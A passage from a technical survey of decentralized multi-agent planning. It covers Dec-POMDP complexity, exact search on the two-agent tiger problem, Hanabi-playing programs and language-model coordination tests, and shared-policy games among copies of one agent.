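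In this version, the second team may hurt itself to hurt the first. Allen studies a milder form of competition, in which the first team has to do well only when the second team also expects a positive reward. This problem is also complete for NEXP^NP, and here the teams can be of any size.

Without a deadline, the problem is undecidable, because it is already undecidable for POMDPs, which are Dec-POMDPs with one agent. Dec-MDPs are undecidable too. Bernstein and colleagues show this by taking any POMDP and adding a second agent that sees the state but cannot influence anything. The two agents' observations together now determine the state, so the problem is a Dec-MDP, but the agent that acts knows no more than before.

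### Teams that are easier to plan for

Goldman and Zilberstein looked for properties that make the problem easier. In their main example, two robots on a grid try to meet as soon as possible. Each robot knows its own position but can't see the other, and its moves sometimes fail. Neither robot's actions affect the other's movements or observations, so only the reward depends on what both robots do.

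A robot's past positions then give it no information about the other robot. Its belief about the other robot's position depends only on the time and the other robot's policy, so its own policy can be a table with one entry for each position and time. On a 10 × 10 grid with 20 steps, that is 2,000 entries per robot. A joint policy is therefore short enough to serve as a certificate, and Goldman and Zilberstein prove that the threshold problem is NP-complete. It is NP-hard because it includes the one-shot team problem of Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis as a special case.

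They also argue that the problem is P-complete if there is a single meeting place and every move costs the same, because each robot then takes its own quickest route. However, this argument assumes that the quickest route is also the one most likely to reach the goal in time. Suppose that five steps remain. One route takes two steps but works only half the time, and a robot that fails keeps moving until the deadline, so a robot on this route moves for 3.5 steps on average. Another route always takes five steps. Which is better depends on how much the meeting is worth and how likely the other robot is to arrive.

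When there are several possible meeting places, the algorithm computes the best routes to each one and compares the results. This gives the optimum only if no robot would ever gain by switching to another meeting place on the way, for example after several failed moves.

*Complexity of Decentralized Control* (Allen and Zilberstein, 2009) showed that other restrictions help much less. When each agent has its own reward and the team's reward is the sum, the problem is still NEXP-complete if the agents can affect each other's states and observations, because the tiling game can be rewritten in this form.

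Planning for agents who interact only by changing each other's available actions is NEXP-complete, even if each agent knows its own local state exactly and has its own reward. Allen and Zilberstein illustrate this kind of interaction with two people who ignore each other except that they share one rowboat for crossing a stream. If one of them takes it across, the other can no longer use it.

The table combines results from both papers for Dec-MDPs with a finite horizon.

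| How the agents are connected | Threshold problem |
|---|---|
| Not at all | P-complete |
| Only through a shared reward | NP-complete |
| Only through each other's states and observations, with separate rewards | NEXP-complete |
| Certain events for one agent change the effects of the other's actions | NEXP-complete |
| The same, with few such dependencies | In NP |
| One agent's choices change which actions the other has available | NEXP-complete |
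| In any way, but with the aim of reaching a goal | NEXP-complete |

"Few" means the number of dependencies grows at most with the logarithm of the number of states. Goldman and Zilberstein left open whether the problem is easier than NEXP when the agents are connected only through the reward but their combined observations do not determine the state.

### What communication changes

In the tiling game, if the agents could exchange their addresses before the query, they could avoid every penalty whether or not a tiling exists. More generally, free and complete communication turns a Dec-MDP into an MDP and a Dec-POMDP into a POMDP.

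If sending messages reduces the team's reward, however, the team also has to plan when to send them. Goldman and Zilberstein show that allowing such messages does not lower the worst-case complexity of the problems they study, because the penalty may be so large that the agents do better without communicating. They also prove that, if all messages carry the same penalty and the agents always exchange them in both directions, agents in a Dec-MDP never need to send anything except their latest observations. Instructions and promises can't improve on this, since the latest observations together reveal the state.

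Agents may also share part of their information automatically. Liu and Zhang (2023), in *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing*, study several such arrangements, including one in which every agent learns the others' observations and actions one step late. They combine sharing with a team version of Golowich and colleagues' observability condition, which requires any two different beliefs about the state to give clearly different probabilities for the agents' joint observations.

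Neither information sharing nor observability is enough alone. Agents that share everything still face a POMDP, which may not be observable. If agents don't share, adding a second agent that sees the state but can't act makes the joint observations fully informative without helping the agent that has to act. Liu and Zhang prove that finding even an approximate equilibrium is PSPACE-hard if either condition is missing. For a team, such an equilibrium is an approximate person-by-person optimum.

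If both conditions hold, the planner can work through the possible shared histories and choose, for each one, a rule for each agent that maps the agent's private information to an action. There are exponentially many complete shared histories, but observability makes old information nearly irrelevant, so the planner only has to consider the recent part of each history. Liu and Zhang find an approximate equilibrium in quasi-polynomial time for all the sharing arrangements they study.

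An approximate team optimum is harder to find because the planner has to choose the best combination of rules at each step. This is a one-shot team problem, and they prove that it is NP-hard even for two agents. They identify three structures that avoid the difficulty:

- Only one agent at a time can influence the state, and the reward is a sum of terms that each depend on one agent's action.
- The agents form a hierarchy in which each one knows all the private information of those below it.
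- The state, observations, rewards and shared information split into separate parts, one for each agent.

A planner can find an approximate team optimum in quasi-polynomial time under each of these structures if observability holds and the agents share information in a suitable way. For example, when the agents share information with a one-step delay, their states, observations and rewards must be separate.

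The sharing delay must also be short. With two observations and two actions, a delay of five steps gives an agent 32 possible private histories and about 4.3 billion rules for responding to them. A 1996 method that Bernstein and colleagues describe assumes that the agents share state information every K steps, and the number of cases to consider grows doubly exponentially with K. Under the structures that Liu and Zhang identify, the planner does not have to try every rule, and its running time is polynomial in the number of private histories. The delay can therefore grow with the logarithm of the horizon while the running time stays at most quasi-polynomial.

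## The two-agent tiger problem and exact search

*Taming Decentralized POMDPs* (Nair, Tambe and colleagues, 2003) introduced the two-agent tiger problem, which researchers have used to test team planners ever since. The problem is small enough to solve exactly at short horizons. Two agents face the same two doors, one of which has a tiger behind it. At each step, each agent listens or opens a door. If both listen, each hears its own growl, which comes from the tiger's side with probability 0.85. Neither agent hears the other's growl or sees what the other does. If either opens a door, the tiger moves to a random side and both agents hear a meaningless growl, so an agent that was listening can't tell that its partner opened a door.

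The reward depends on both actions:

| What the agents do | Reward |
|---|---|
| Both open the treasure door | 20 |
| One opens the treasure door, the other listens | 9 |
| Both listen | −2 |
| Both open the tiger's door | −50 |
| They open different doors | −100 |
| One opens the tiger's door, the other listens | −101 |

With three actions and two possible growls, each agent has 27 policies at horizon 2, which gives 729 joint policies. The number of joint policies rises to about 4.8 million at horizon 3 and about 2 × 10^14 at horizon 4.

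### The best joint policies

At horizon 2, the agents' best policy is to listen twice, which earns −4 points. At horizon 3, each agent should listen twice, then open a door if its two growls agree and listen again if they don't. Both agents then open the treasure door 52% of the time and open different doors 3% of the time, and the team earns 5.19 points on average. At horizon 4, they should listen three times and open a door only if all three growls agree, which earns 4.80. The extra step lowers the value because the team can't stop early. *MAA* (Szer, Charpillet and Zilberstein, 2012) reports the same optimal values from exact search.

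If the agents could tell each other what they heard, they would not have to listen for so long. When both hear a growl from the same side, the tiger is 97% likely to be there, so they could open the other door after listening once. Sharing what they heard would raise the expected reward at horizon 2 from −4 to 10.8 points.

Having a partner can also make an agent wait longer than it would alone, although it needs almost the same evidence. At the last step, an agent whose partner follows the three-step policy should open a door if it is at least 90.5% sure where the tiger is, compared with 90% on its own. The agent waits longer because it doesn't know what its partner has done. Suppose its first two growls disagree. Alone and with plenty of time left, it could count its third growl and open a door at step 5. In the team, there is a 74.5% chance that its partner opened a door at step 3, which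 would make the third growl meaningless. The agent therefore ignores that growl, listens at steps 4 and 5, and can't open a door until step 6.

The optimal values at longer horizons fit this pattern of fixed rounds. Koops, Jansen and colleagues (2023) computed them up to horizon 12 in *Recursive Small-Step Multi-Agent A∗ for Dec-POMDPs*. From horizon 6 onward, each is a sum of values chosen from the optima for horizons 3, 4 and 5, with repeats allowed. For example, the optima at horizons 6 and 12 are 10.38 and 20.76, which are two and four times the horizon-3 optimum of 5.19. A team with 12 steps can therefore play optimally by repeating the three-step policy four times.

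### Improving one agent's policy at a time

JESP, which Nair and colleagues presented in the same paper, applies alternating improvement to agents who act over time. It starts from a random joint policy and replaces each agent's policy in turn with the best reply to the other's.

Finding each reply by trying every policy took 318 seconds at horizon 3. A faster version, which treats the search for a reply as a POMDP, took 30 seconds at horizon 7.

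JESP always stops at a person-by-person optimum, which Szer and colleagues note can be arbitrarily bad. Nair and colleagues tried only three random starts and give no success rates. They report that JESP found the team optimum at horizons 2 and 3 with the rewards above. They also tested a version in which opening the tiger's door together carries no penalty. The best policy is then for both agents to open the same door at every step without listening, which earns 10 points per step. JESP sometimes stopped at a worse policy. For example, if both agents always listen, they earn −4 at horizon 2 instead of 20, but either agent would lower the score further by opening a door alone.

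We can calculate how often JESP succeeds with the original rewards and horizon 2. Suppose agent 2 starts with a policy chosen uniformly at random from its 27, and agent 1 replies first.

| Where JESP stops | Value | Starts (out of 27) |
|---|---|---|
| Both listen twice | −4 | 4 |
| They listen at one step and open the same door at the other, whatever they hear | −17 | 18 |
| They open the same door as each other at both steps | −30 | 4 |
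| Each listens, then opens the door its growl came from | −63 | 1 |

In the last case the agents will probably both open the tiger's door, yet neither can gain by changing its policy alone. If one agent is about to open the tiger's door, the other loses 50 points by opening it too, 101 by listening and 100 by opening the other door.

Nair and colleagues suggest restarting JESP from new random policies. In this example, 20 random starts would find the team optimum with probability 96%.

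### Searching with an optimistic bound

Exact search has to prove that no joint policy is better than the one it returns, without evaluating them all. In 2005, Szer and colleagues introduced MAA∗ (multi-agent A∗), which adapts the standard search algorithm A∗. It builds joint policies one step at a time and computes an upper bound on the value of any completion of each partial policy. It can discard a partial policy once the bound is no higher than the value of a complete policy it has already found.

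A simple way to get a bound is to suppose that the agents see the state from the next step onward. In the tiger problem, they would then earn 20 points at every remaining step. At horizon 3, the search goes as follows:

1. It lists the nine pairs of first actions. Listening together has a bound of −2 + 40 = 38. Opening the same door has an expected reward of −15 and therefore a bound of 25.
2. It extends the pair with the highest bound by adding what each agent does after its first growl. Each agent has nine rules for this, so there are 81 extensions. The best one is to listen again, with a bound of −4 + 20 = 16.
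3. It next extends the two partial policies that begin with opening the same door, because their bound of 25 is higher than 16. None of their extensions has a bound above 3. The search then returns to "listen twice", which has 6,561 completions, and finds that the best of them earns 5.19.
4. It discards every partial policy with a bound below 5.19. Fifteen others remain, including the one in which both agents open a door after a single growl, with a bound of 5.8. The search has to complete all fifteen before it can be certain that 5.19 is the optimum.

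This makes 9 + 3 × 81 + 16 × 6,561 = 105,228 evaluations, which matches the number Szer and colleagues report. It is about 2% of the number of joint policies.

At horizon 4, MAA∗ evaluated 945 million policies and ran for several hours. At horizon 5, a single partial policy covering the first four steps has about 1.9 × 10^15 completions. Oliehoek, Spaan and colleagues explain in *Incremental Clustering and Expansion for Faster Optimal Planning in Decentralized POMDPs* (2014) that completing one such policy takes about as much work as a brute-force search of the whole problem. Seuken and Zilberstein had therefore concluded that MAA∗ could extend the solvable horizon by at most one step.

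### Merging equivalent histories

Oliehoek and colleagues showed that a planner can often handle much longer horizons by merging equivalent histories. Two histories of an agent are equivalent if they give the same joint probabilities for the state and the partner's history. The agent can then take the same action after both without lowering the team's expected reward.

In the tiger problem, the order of the growls doesn't matter while both agents are listening. An agent that has heard "left, right" considers the tiger equally likely to be on either side and assigns the same probabilities to its partner's growls as an agent that has heard "right, left". After four listens, each agent therefore has five distinct cases (zero to four growls from the left) instead of 16 histories. This reduces the number of completions from 1.9 × 10^15 to 59,049.

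Their algorithm, GMAA∗-ICE, also generates the extensions of a partial policy one at a time. It starts with the best extension and produces the next one only when that one could be the most promising candidate in the whole search.

A tighter upper bound lets the search discard more policies, but it takes longer to compute. In the tiger problem at horizon 3, the optimal value is 5.19. Assuming that the agents can see the tiger gives an upper bound of 60, and assuming that they only share the growls they hear gives 13.0. Assuming that they share the growls one step late gives an even tighter bound. However, Koops and colleagues found this bound infeasible to compute for a problem about Mars rovers, where each agent has six actions and eight observations. The computation includes a factor of 6^16, or about 2.8 trillion.

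### Fixing one action at a time

RS-MAA∗ (recursive small-step MAA∗), an algorithm by Koops and colleagues, chooses one agent's action after one history at a time. A partial policy in the tiger problem then has three extensions instead of thousands. At horizon 3, the search tree has 14 levels instead of three, but the planner can discard a bad choice before it chooses the remaining actions for that time step.

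RS-MAA∗ computes an upper bound by assuming that the agents share their observations once, early on, and then continue separately. This leaves a shorter team problem, which the algorithm solves recursively. It usually stops this inner search after 200 partial policies, which it can do because the highest bound still in the queue is a valid upper bound on the optimum. The bound is very tight in the tiger problem because opening a door makes earlier growls irrelevant.

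RS-MAA∗ solved horizon 7 in 2 seconds and horizon 12 in about 13 minutes. Merging is still essential, because without it the algorithm ran out of memory at horizon 7.

For longer horizons, *Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A\** (Koops, Junges and Jansen, 2024) uses two searches that don't have to find the exact optimum. One looks for a good policy among those that depend only on each agent's latest few observations, dropping the less promising candidates. The other computes an upper bound by supposing that the agents learn the state every few steps. The planner then only has to consider beliefs that can arise within a few steps of a known state, and their number doesn't grow with the horizon. In Box Pushing, where two agents can move small boxes alone but need each other to move a large one, the policies came within 1% of the upper bound for horizons up to 100.

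This is a guarantee for particular instances. No algorithm can give such a guarantee efficiently for every team problem, because approximation is NEXP-hard too.

*A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (2026) extends RS-MAA∗ into an exact algorithm for a more general problem, in which chance determines the steps at which agents can communicate. At each step, the planner chooses joint actions for the histories the agents have shared and individual actions for those that are still private.

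### Which problems exact search can solve

The longest horizon solved exactly in the tiger problem rose from 4 in 2005 to 5 in 2009, 6 in 2011 and 12 in 2023. The table gives the longest solved horizons for several standard two-agent problems. The figures for MAA∗ come from Szer and colleagues. The others come from tests by Koops and colleagues, who allowed an hour and 16 GB of memory per run and adjusted the settings of RS-MAA∗ for Box Pushing and the broadcast channel.

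| Problem | MAA∗ (2005) | GMAA∗-ICE (2011) | RS-MAA∗ (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| Firefighting, three houses | – | 7 | 6 |
| Firefighting, four houses | – | 3 | 4 |
| Meeting on a 2 × 2 grid | – | 4 | 6 |
| Meeting on a 3 × 3 grid | – | 5 | 6 |
| Box Pushing | – | 4 | 5 |
| Mars rovers | – | 4 | 9 |
| Recycling robots | – | 80 | 1,500 |
| Broadcast channel | 4 | 500 | 2,000 |
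| Hotel | – | 2,000 | 2,000 |

The last three problems can be solved over much longer horizons because the number of distinct cases after merging stays constant. Each extra step then adds only a fixed number of choices, whereas without merging the number of histories grows exponentially.

In two of them, the recycling and hotel problems, the reason is independence. Koops (2024) notes in *A∗ Algorithms for Dec-POMDPs* that neither agent affects the other's local state or observations, and that the two agents' observations together reveal the full state. Goldman and Zilberstein proved that this class of problems is NP-complete. A recycling robot, for instance, only needs to know its own battery level and the time.

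The 3 × 3 grid belongs to the same class, but exact search has only reached horizon 6 on it. Each agent has nine positions and five actions, so it has 5^9 (about 2 million) possible rules for each step. A recycling robot has two battery levels and three actions, so it has nine possible rules.

The tiger problem is not in this class, because an agent that opens a door changes what its partner hears. It is still easier than the worst case, since each round of listening adds only one distinct case per agent and opening a door makes the past irrelevant. In the firefighting problem with three houses, Koops and colleagues found nothing that could be merged at horizon 5, and RS-MAA∗ ran out of memory at horizon 7.

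The tiling game behind the NEXP-hardness proof allows no merging of cell addresses. Two different addresses always give an agent different beliefs about the bits the process has stored, and a valid tiling may need a different tile for each.

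## Hanabi and planning from shared information

Exact search has solved the two-agent tiger problem for at most 12 steps. A two-player game of Hanabi, a card game, can last 65 moves, and there are about 6 × 10^13 possible pairs of opening hands. Even so, programs have averaged 24.6 out of 25 points since 2020. Much of this progress builds on a method that plans from the information all players share.

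### The game

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which each player sees everyone's cards except their own. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed it as a test for AI. The deck has 50 cards in five colors, and each color has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The team builds a stack for each color in order from 1 to 5 and earns a point for each card added.

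On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. To give a hint, the player names a color or a rank and points out all of one partner's cards that match it. Each hint uses one of eight tokens, and discarding a card or completing a stack restores one. The team loses one of its three lives when a player plays a wrong card. If it loses all three, its score is 0 under the official rules, although many researchers count the points earned up to then.

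Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints, too few to identify all 25 cards it has to play. Good players therefore also draw conclusions from a partner's choice of hint. In a move called the finesse, they use one hint to convey information about two cards. For example, player 1 tells player 3 that a card is a 2. Player 3 will probably play it because the white 2 is playable, but the card is the red 2, and nobody has played the red 1. Player 2 moves before player 3 and can see that the card is red. The only sensible reason for the hint is that player 2 holds the red 1 without knowing it, so player 2 plays their newest card, which is the red 1, and player 3 can then play the red 2.

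### An imagined coordinator

Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, give a general method for planning in such teams. They imagine a coordinator who sees only the information that all members share. In two-player Hanabi, this includes the stacks, the discards and all past moves and hints, but neither hand. The coordinator gives each player a prescription, a map from each possible state of the player's private information to an action. The player then takes the action that the map assigns to their actual private information.

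The coordinator is a single decision-maker who forgets nothing, so its problem is a POMDP:

- The hidden state is the state of the process together with everyone's private information.
- The actions are prescriptions.
- The observations are whatever the players come to share next.

In the two-robot corridor, a distribution over positions was not enough for planning because it left out what the other robot had seen, which the coordinator's belief includes.

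Each player can do the coordinator's calculations alone and get the same prescriptions, because the calculations use only shared information. The team therefore doesn't need a real coordinator. Nayyar and colleagues prove that the coordinator's best plan has the same value as the team's best joint policy.

The method saves work even if the team acts only once. Suppose two members see one shared bit, each also sees a private bit, and each chooses between two actions. Each member has 16 policies, so there are 256 joint policies. The coordinator can treat the two values of the shared bit separately and compare 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of prescriptions for each, or 32 in total.

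### How a prescription gives an action its meaning

A game with two cards shows how this works over time. Each player gets a red or a black card, with equal probability, and sees only that card. Player 1 presses a left or a right button, and pressing the right button loses the team 2 points. Player 2 sees which button Player 1 pressed and then says whether the two cards have the same color. A correct answer earns the team 10 points.

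| Prescription for player 1 | What player 2 learns | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Left with either card | Nothing | 5 |
| Right with either card | Nothing | 3 |
| Left with red, right with black | Player 1's card | 9 |
| Left with black, right with red | Player 1's card | 9 |

Let b(x) be the shared probability that player 1 has card x. If the prescription is γ and player 1 takes action u, the new probability is

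b′(x) = b(x) / (total probability of the cards that γ maps to u)

if γ(x) = u, and 0 otherwise. Under "right with either card", pressing the right button leaves the probability of black at 1/2. Under "left with red, right with black", it raises that probability to 1. The meaning of the action therefore depends on what player 1 would have done with the other card.

If q is the probability of black after player 1's move, player 2 can expect to earn 10 · max(q, 1 − q). The coordinator uses this value to compare the four prescriptions and finds a joint policy that earns 9 points. A planner that improves one player's policy at a time may miss it. If player 1 always presses left and player 2 ignores the button, they score 5, and neither player can raise that score by changing only their own policy.

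### Where the difficulty goes

A player with n possible pieces of private information and k actions has k^n possible prescriptions. For n = 10 and k = 3 that is 59,049, and two such players acting at the same time have about 3.5 billion pairs of prescriptions. In two-player Hanabi, a player may see any of nearly 10 million hands and has up to 20 moves, so the number of possible prescriptions for a single turn has about 13 million digits.

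The conversion doesn't make team planning easy in the worst case, because the resulting POMDP can be far larger than the original problem. In the tiling game from the NEXP-hardness proof, the agents share no information, so a prescription for the query step assigns a tile type to every cell, and finding the best prescription means finding a tiling. The belief also covers about 10^24 pairs of addresses in the 84-step game.

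The method is most useful when the players have little private information. For example, with two observations, two actions and a one-step sharing delay, each player has only four possible prescriptions.

When the players share nothing, the coordinator never observes anything. Its belief then depends only on the prescriptions it has already chosen, so a planner can compute it in advance. In *Optimally Solving Dec-POMDPs as Continuous-State MDPs* (which first appeared in 2013), Dibangoye, Amato and colleagues plan with such distributions over states and joint histories, called occupancy states.

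In the two-agent tiger problem, the occupancy state after both agents have listened once has eight entries, one for each combination of the tiger's side and the side on which each agent heard it. For example, the probability that the tiger is on the left and both agents heard it there is 0.5 × 0.85², or about 0.361. The planner then chooses one of 81 pairs of rules that map growls to actions.

Dynamic programming works here because the past affects future rewards only through the occupancy state. For example, opening the left door together and opening the right door together lead to the same occupancy state, so the planner solves the remaining steps only once.

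As in the one-agent tiger problem, the optimal value is a maximum of linear functions, so planners can adapt POMDP algorithms. But the distribution has about 2.1 million entries after ten listens, unless the planner merges equivalent histories.

Some teams can plan from much less information. *Scaling Up Decentralized MDPs Through Heuristic Search* (2012) shows that a distribution over states is enough for Dec-MDPs in which no agent affects another's state or observations. For two robots trying to meet on a 10 × 10 grid, that distribution has 10,000 entries at every step, however long the horizon. *ε-Optimally Solving Zero-Sum POSGs* (2024) notes that the occupancy state reduces to an ordinary belief if all actions and observations are public.

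*Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs* (2024) shows that the planner can also choose the agents' rules one agent at a time, instead of all at once, and still find an optimal joint policy.

### Two programs that play Hanabi

Foerster, Song and colleagues applied the coordinator's method to Hanabi in *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Their program, BAD, represents the prescriptions with a neural network instead of listing them. The network takes the shared belief and one hand the partner might hold, and returns a probability for each move. The players use the same random numbers to draw a move for each hand, so they agree on the full map from hands to moves.

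After each move, BAD samples possible hands and checks which of them lead to that move under the map. It then updates the shared belief, which it stores as separate probabilities for each card. Storing them separately is an approximation, because one player's cards affect the probabilities of the other's.

BAD averaged 24.174 points in two-player games and scored perfectly in 59% of them. The best hand-written program averaged 23.37, and earlier learning programs scored about 9 points less than BAD. However, a network that Foerster and colleagues trained without the inference from moves averaged 23.919, so the inference added only about a quarter of a point.

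The program developed its own conventions. A hint of "red" or "yellow" meant the partner should play their newest card, and the partner did so more than 80% of the time. Foerster and colleagues estimate that about 40% of the information came from conventions rather than from the literal content of hints or counting cards.

*Improving Policies via Search in Cooperative Partially Observable Games* (Lerer, Hu and colleagues, 2020) introduced SPARTA, which adds search during play to a blueprint, a complete policy that all players know. In the simpler version, only one player searches, which reduces the problem to a POMDP. That player tries each possible move in many simulated games, with everyone following the blueprint afterward, and picks the move with the highest average score. These simulations resemble POMCP's rollouts, but without a search tree.

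If both players searched independently, each would misread the other's moves, because neither would be following the blueprint. So in the joint version, the players repeat each other's searches with the same random numbers. They have to do this for every hand the searching player might have seen, which recovers the whole prescription. That could take 10 million searches, so they agree on a limit. With a limit of 10,000 and the option to wait until later hints rule out more hands, a player could search on 86% of turns.

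Lerer and colleagues prove that search never lowers the expected score below the blueprint's, except for a sampling error that shrinks with the number of simulations. SPARTA averaged 24.61 points with two players. Lerer and colleagues give the previous best as 24.08, which suggests that they counted lost games as 0. BAD scores 23.917 by that rule.

Looking further ahead takes a lot of computation. *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2021) estimates that a joint search two moves deep would have to compare about 20^20 (10^26) joint policies.

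By 2022, players trained together had little left to gain. *Is Vanilla Policy Gradient Overlooked?* (2022) lists best average scores of 24.62 points for two players, 24.83 for three, 24.96 for four and 24.94 for five. The records for three or more players combine SPARTA with a hand-written program that uses an arithmetic code. With five players, a hint can go to any of four partners and name either a color or a rank, so there are eight kinds of hint. The player giving the hint can work out which of eight numbered instructions suits each partner, add up the numbers and signal the remainder after division by 8. Each partner sees the other three partners' hands, so they can work out those three instructions and subtract them from the signaled number, again taking the remainder after division by 8, to find their own. With two players there are only two kinds of hint, and Foerster and colleagues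 report that such codes score only 17.8 points.

### Unfamiliar partners

All these scores assume the players have agreed on their policies. The two-card game has two equally good ways to signal. If each player picks one at random, they agree half the time and earn 9. Otherwise player 2 is always wrong and they earn −1. The average is 4, less than the 5 they would earn without signaling.

BAD's rule about red and yellow has the same weakness, because another training run could use white and blue instead. *The Convention Gap* (2026) reports that the conventions of programs like BAD often fail with independently trained partners, and it describes two remedies. Other-Play favors policies that still work if the partner has relabeled interchangeable features, such as the colors. Off-belief learning trains agents to interpret past moves as if a fixed policy had produced them, so the moves carry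 no private code. Agents trained with Other-Play scored higher with human partners than agents trained only with copies of themselves.

The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) offers a standard test in which programs play Hanabi with models trained to imitate human players, and its results show that coordinating with people is still difficult.

Language models can play Hanabi without being trained to play it. Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, tested 17 of them in teams of two to five copies of the same model. The best averaged 15 to 18 points, compared with about 18 to 23 for experienced human players. Each average covers only ten games, and lost games keep the points scored before the loss. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. When different models played together, they scored between what each scored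 with its own copies, whereas specialized programs often do far worse with unfamiliar partners. One possible reason is that language models have learned from the same human writing about Hanabi.

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) found more serious failures in smaller games. In one, Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob earns 10 points for guessing which it is but loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can switch a light on or off without losing points, or give up 5 points to let Bob see the animal. Strangers should choose to reveal the animal, because they have not agreed on what the light means. But Gemini 3 Pro switched the light on for a cat, GPT-5.2 took that to mean a dog, and each described its choice as the usual or natural one. In a reduced version of Hanabi, most failures also came from mismatched conventions. For example, one player assumed that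 its partner would hint only at cards worth playing, but the partner did not follow that rule.

Newer models are not consistently better. Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 paid to show the animal more often when they reasoned for longer, but GPT-5.6 Sol paid far less often than GPT-5.2. Telling the models to avoid arbitrary conventions made them pay consistently, but in other games it stopped them from forming useful conventions during play.

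Hayler and colleagues also told the models that their partner was an identical copy, which should make it easier to settle on a code. GPT-5.2 had paid in about 75% of cases without this information, but with it, the model paid in only about 5% and otherwise switched the light on, whichever animal it saw. A prescription that switches the light on for both animals gives Bob no information about which one it was.

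## Many copies of one agent running one policy

Two copies of the same program follow the same policy, so they can act differently only if they observe different things or choose at random. In 2010 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about decision theory, illustrated this with a small example. An agent learns that someone has copied it and numbered the copies 1 and 2. Each copy sees its own number and picks A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they pick different options and nothing otherwise.

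A shared policy assigns one of the two options to each of the two numbers. There are four such policies, and two of them win: "A on 1, B on 2" and "B on 1, A on 2".

Choosing each answer separately need not find either one. Suppose copy 1 tries to work out whether A or B is better, given that it has seen the number 1. It has to assume something about how copy 2's answer depends on its own. If copy 2 always ends up with the same option, A and B are both worth $0. If copy 2 always ends up with the opposite option, both are worth $10. Either way there is a tie, and if the copies break ties alphabetically, both pick A and lose. (An agent that happens to start with the right beliefs about the other copy can still win, but nothing in the procedure supplies those beliefs.)

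*Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) formally defines this procedure and Dai's replacement for it. In the replacement, the agent scores every complete map without using its observation, picks the best one, and then looks up the answer for the number it has seen. Copies with the same code break ties between maps in the same way, so they choose the same map and win.

A planner can easily compare four maps, but with 20 observations and three possible answers to each, there are about 3.5 billion. In general, the planner has no fast way to find the best one.

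### Coloring a graph

Dai's example is the smallest case of a game on a graph, a set of points with edges between some of them. The process draws an edge at random and shows each copy one end of it, with a coin flip deciding which copy sees which end. Each copy names red, green or blue, and the copies win if their colors differ. Dai's version has two points, one edge and two colors.

A shared map gives every point a color. The copies win with a probability equal to the fraction of edges whose ends have different colors, so they can always win exactly when the graph is 3-colorable. Deciding whether a graph is 3-colorable is NP-complete, so deciding whether the copies can always win is NP-complete too.

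If four points are all joined to each other and there are three colors, two of the points must share a color, so the best map loses on one of the six edges and wins 5/6 of the time. Randomizing doesn't help, because the copies never see the same point. The chance of winning is therefore linear in the color probabilities at any one point, and some fixed color does at least as well there.

Two agents with separate maps can win every time on any graph, because one can always say "red" and the other "blue". So the game is hard only because the copies share a map. The difficulty also disappears if each copy sees a label, "first" or "second", along with its point, since a single map can then assign red to "first" and blue to "second".

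The planner can easily find a fairly good map by coloring the points one at a time, giving each the color least common among its already colored neighbors. Each point then clashes with at most a third of those neighbors, so the map wins at least 2/3 of the time.

Improving one answer at a time can fail to find a perfect map. Suppose two red points share an edge, each also has its own green neighbor and its own blue neighbor, and there are no other edges. This map wins on four of the five edges. Recoloring either red point only moves the clash to a different edge, although two colors are enough for a perfect map.

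Treating each point as a separate player who chooses its color gives a network coordination game like those for one-shot teams. Because the copies share one map, an edge can connect any two observations, which is not possible with two separate policies. The hardness theorem of Anagnostides and colleagues therefore applies directly. With arbitrary edge payoffs, it is CLS-complete to find a map, randomized or not, that no change at a single observation would improve.

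### Graphs too large to list

A short description can define a very large graph. Suppose each point's name is a string of n bits, and a circuit (a network of logic gates) takes two names and computes whether an edge joins those points. The process draws two names at random, shows one to each copy, and lets the copies win automatically if there is no edge.

Papadimitriou and Yannakakis proved in 1986 that deciding whether a graph is 3-colorable is NEXP-complete when a circuit describes the graph. Deciding whether the copies can always win is therefore also NEXP-complete, even though each copy acts only once. With 20-bit names, the graph has about a million points, and the number of possible shared maps from names to colors has about 500,000 digits. Two agents with separate policies can still always win if one always says "red" and the other always says "blue".

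As in other reductions of this kind, the difference between an optimal policy and a flawed one may be tiny. If a map for 20-bit names gives the same color to the ends of just one edge, the copies lose about once in 550 billion games. The theorem therefore shows that a perfect map is hard to find, but not that a nearly perfect one is hard to find.

### The tiling game with a single policy

In the coloring game, requiring the agents to share a policy makes an easy problem hard. Two-agent planning over many steps, however, is NEXP-complete whether or not the agents must share a policy.

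Planning a shared policy for two agents is at least as hard as planning a separate policy for each. If each agent's number is added to its observations, a single shared policy can contain two separate policies, one for histories that begin with "1" and one for histories that begin with "2". This turns every two-agent problem into a shared-policy problem of about the same size. The shared-policy problem is still in NEXP, because one table of actions serves as the certificate.

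The tiling reduction works even without such numbers. Bernstein and colleagues let each agent see the bits of its own address, the tile it named and one stored bit of the other agent's address, but their notation gives these items different names for agent 1 and agent 2. If we rename them "own address bit", "own tile" and "other's stored bit", both agents have the same set of possible observations. We then have to check both directions of the proof:

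- If a valid tiling exists, the two policies in the proof are identical after the renaming. Each agent waits, names the tile for its own cell and repeats its own address. A shared policy can therefore avoid every penalty.
- If no valid tiling exists, the proof shows that every joint policy risks a penalty. This includes joint policies in which both agents follow the same map.

Sharing one policy does not disadvantage the agents in the tiling game. The game sometimes gives both agents the same cell and penalizes them for naming different tiles, so even separate policies would have to agree.

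A similar test would remove the advantage of separate maps in the coloring game. Half the time, the process would show both copies the same point and require the same color. On the graph with four points, agents that always answer "red" and "blue" respectively would then win only half the time. The best result is 11/12, whether or not the agents share a map. On a general graph, two separate maps can win every time only if they are the same 3-coloring.

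### Copies that cannot tell their situations apart

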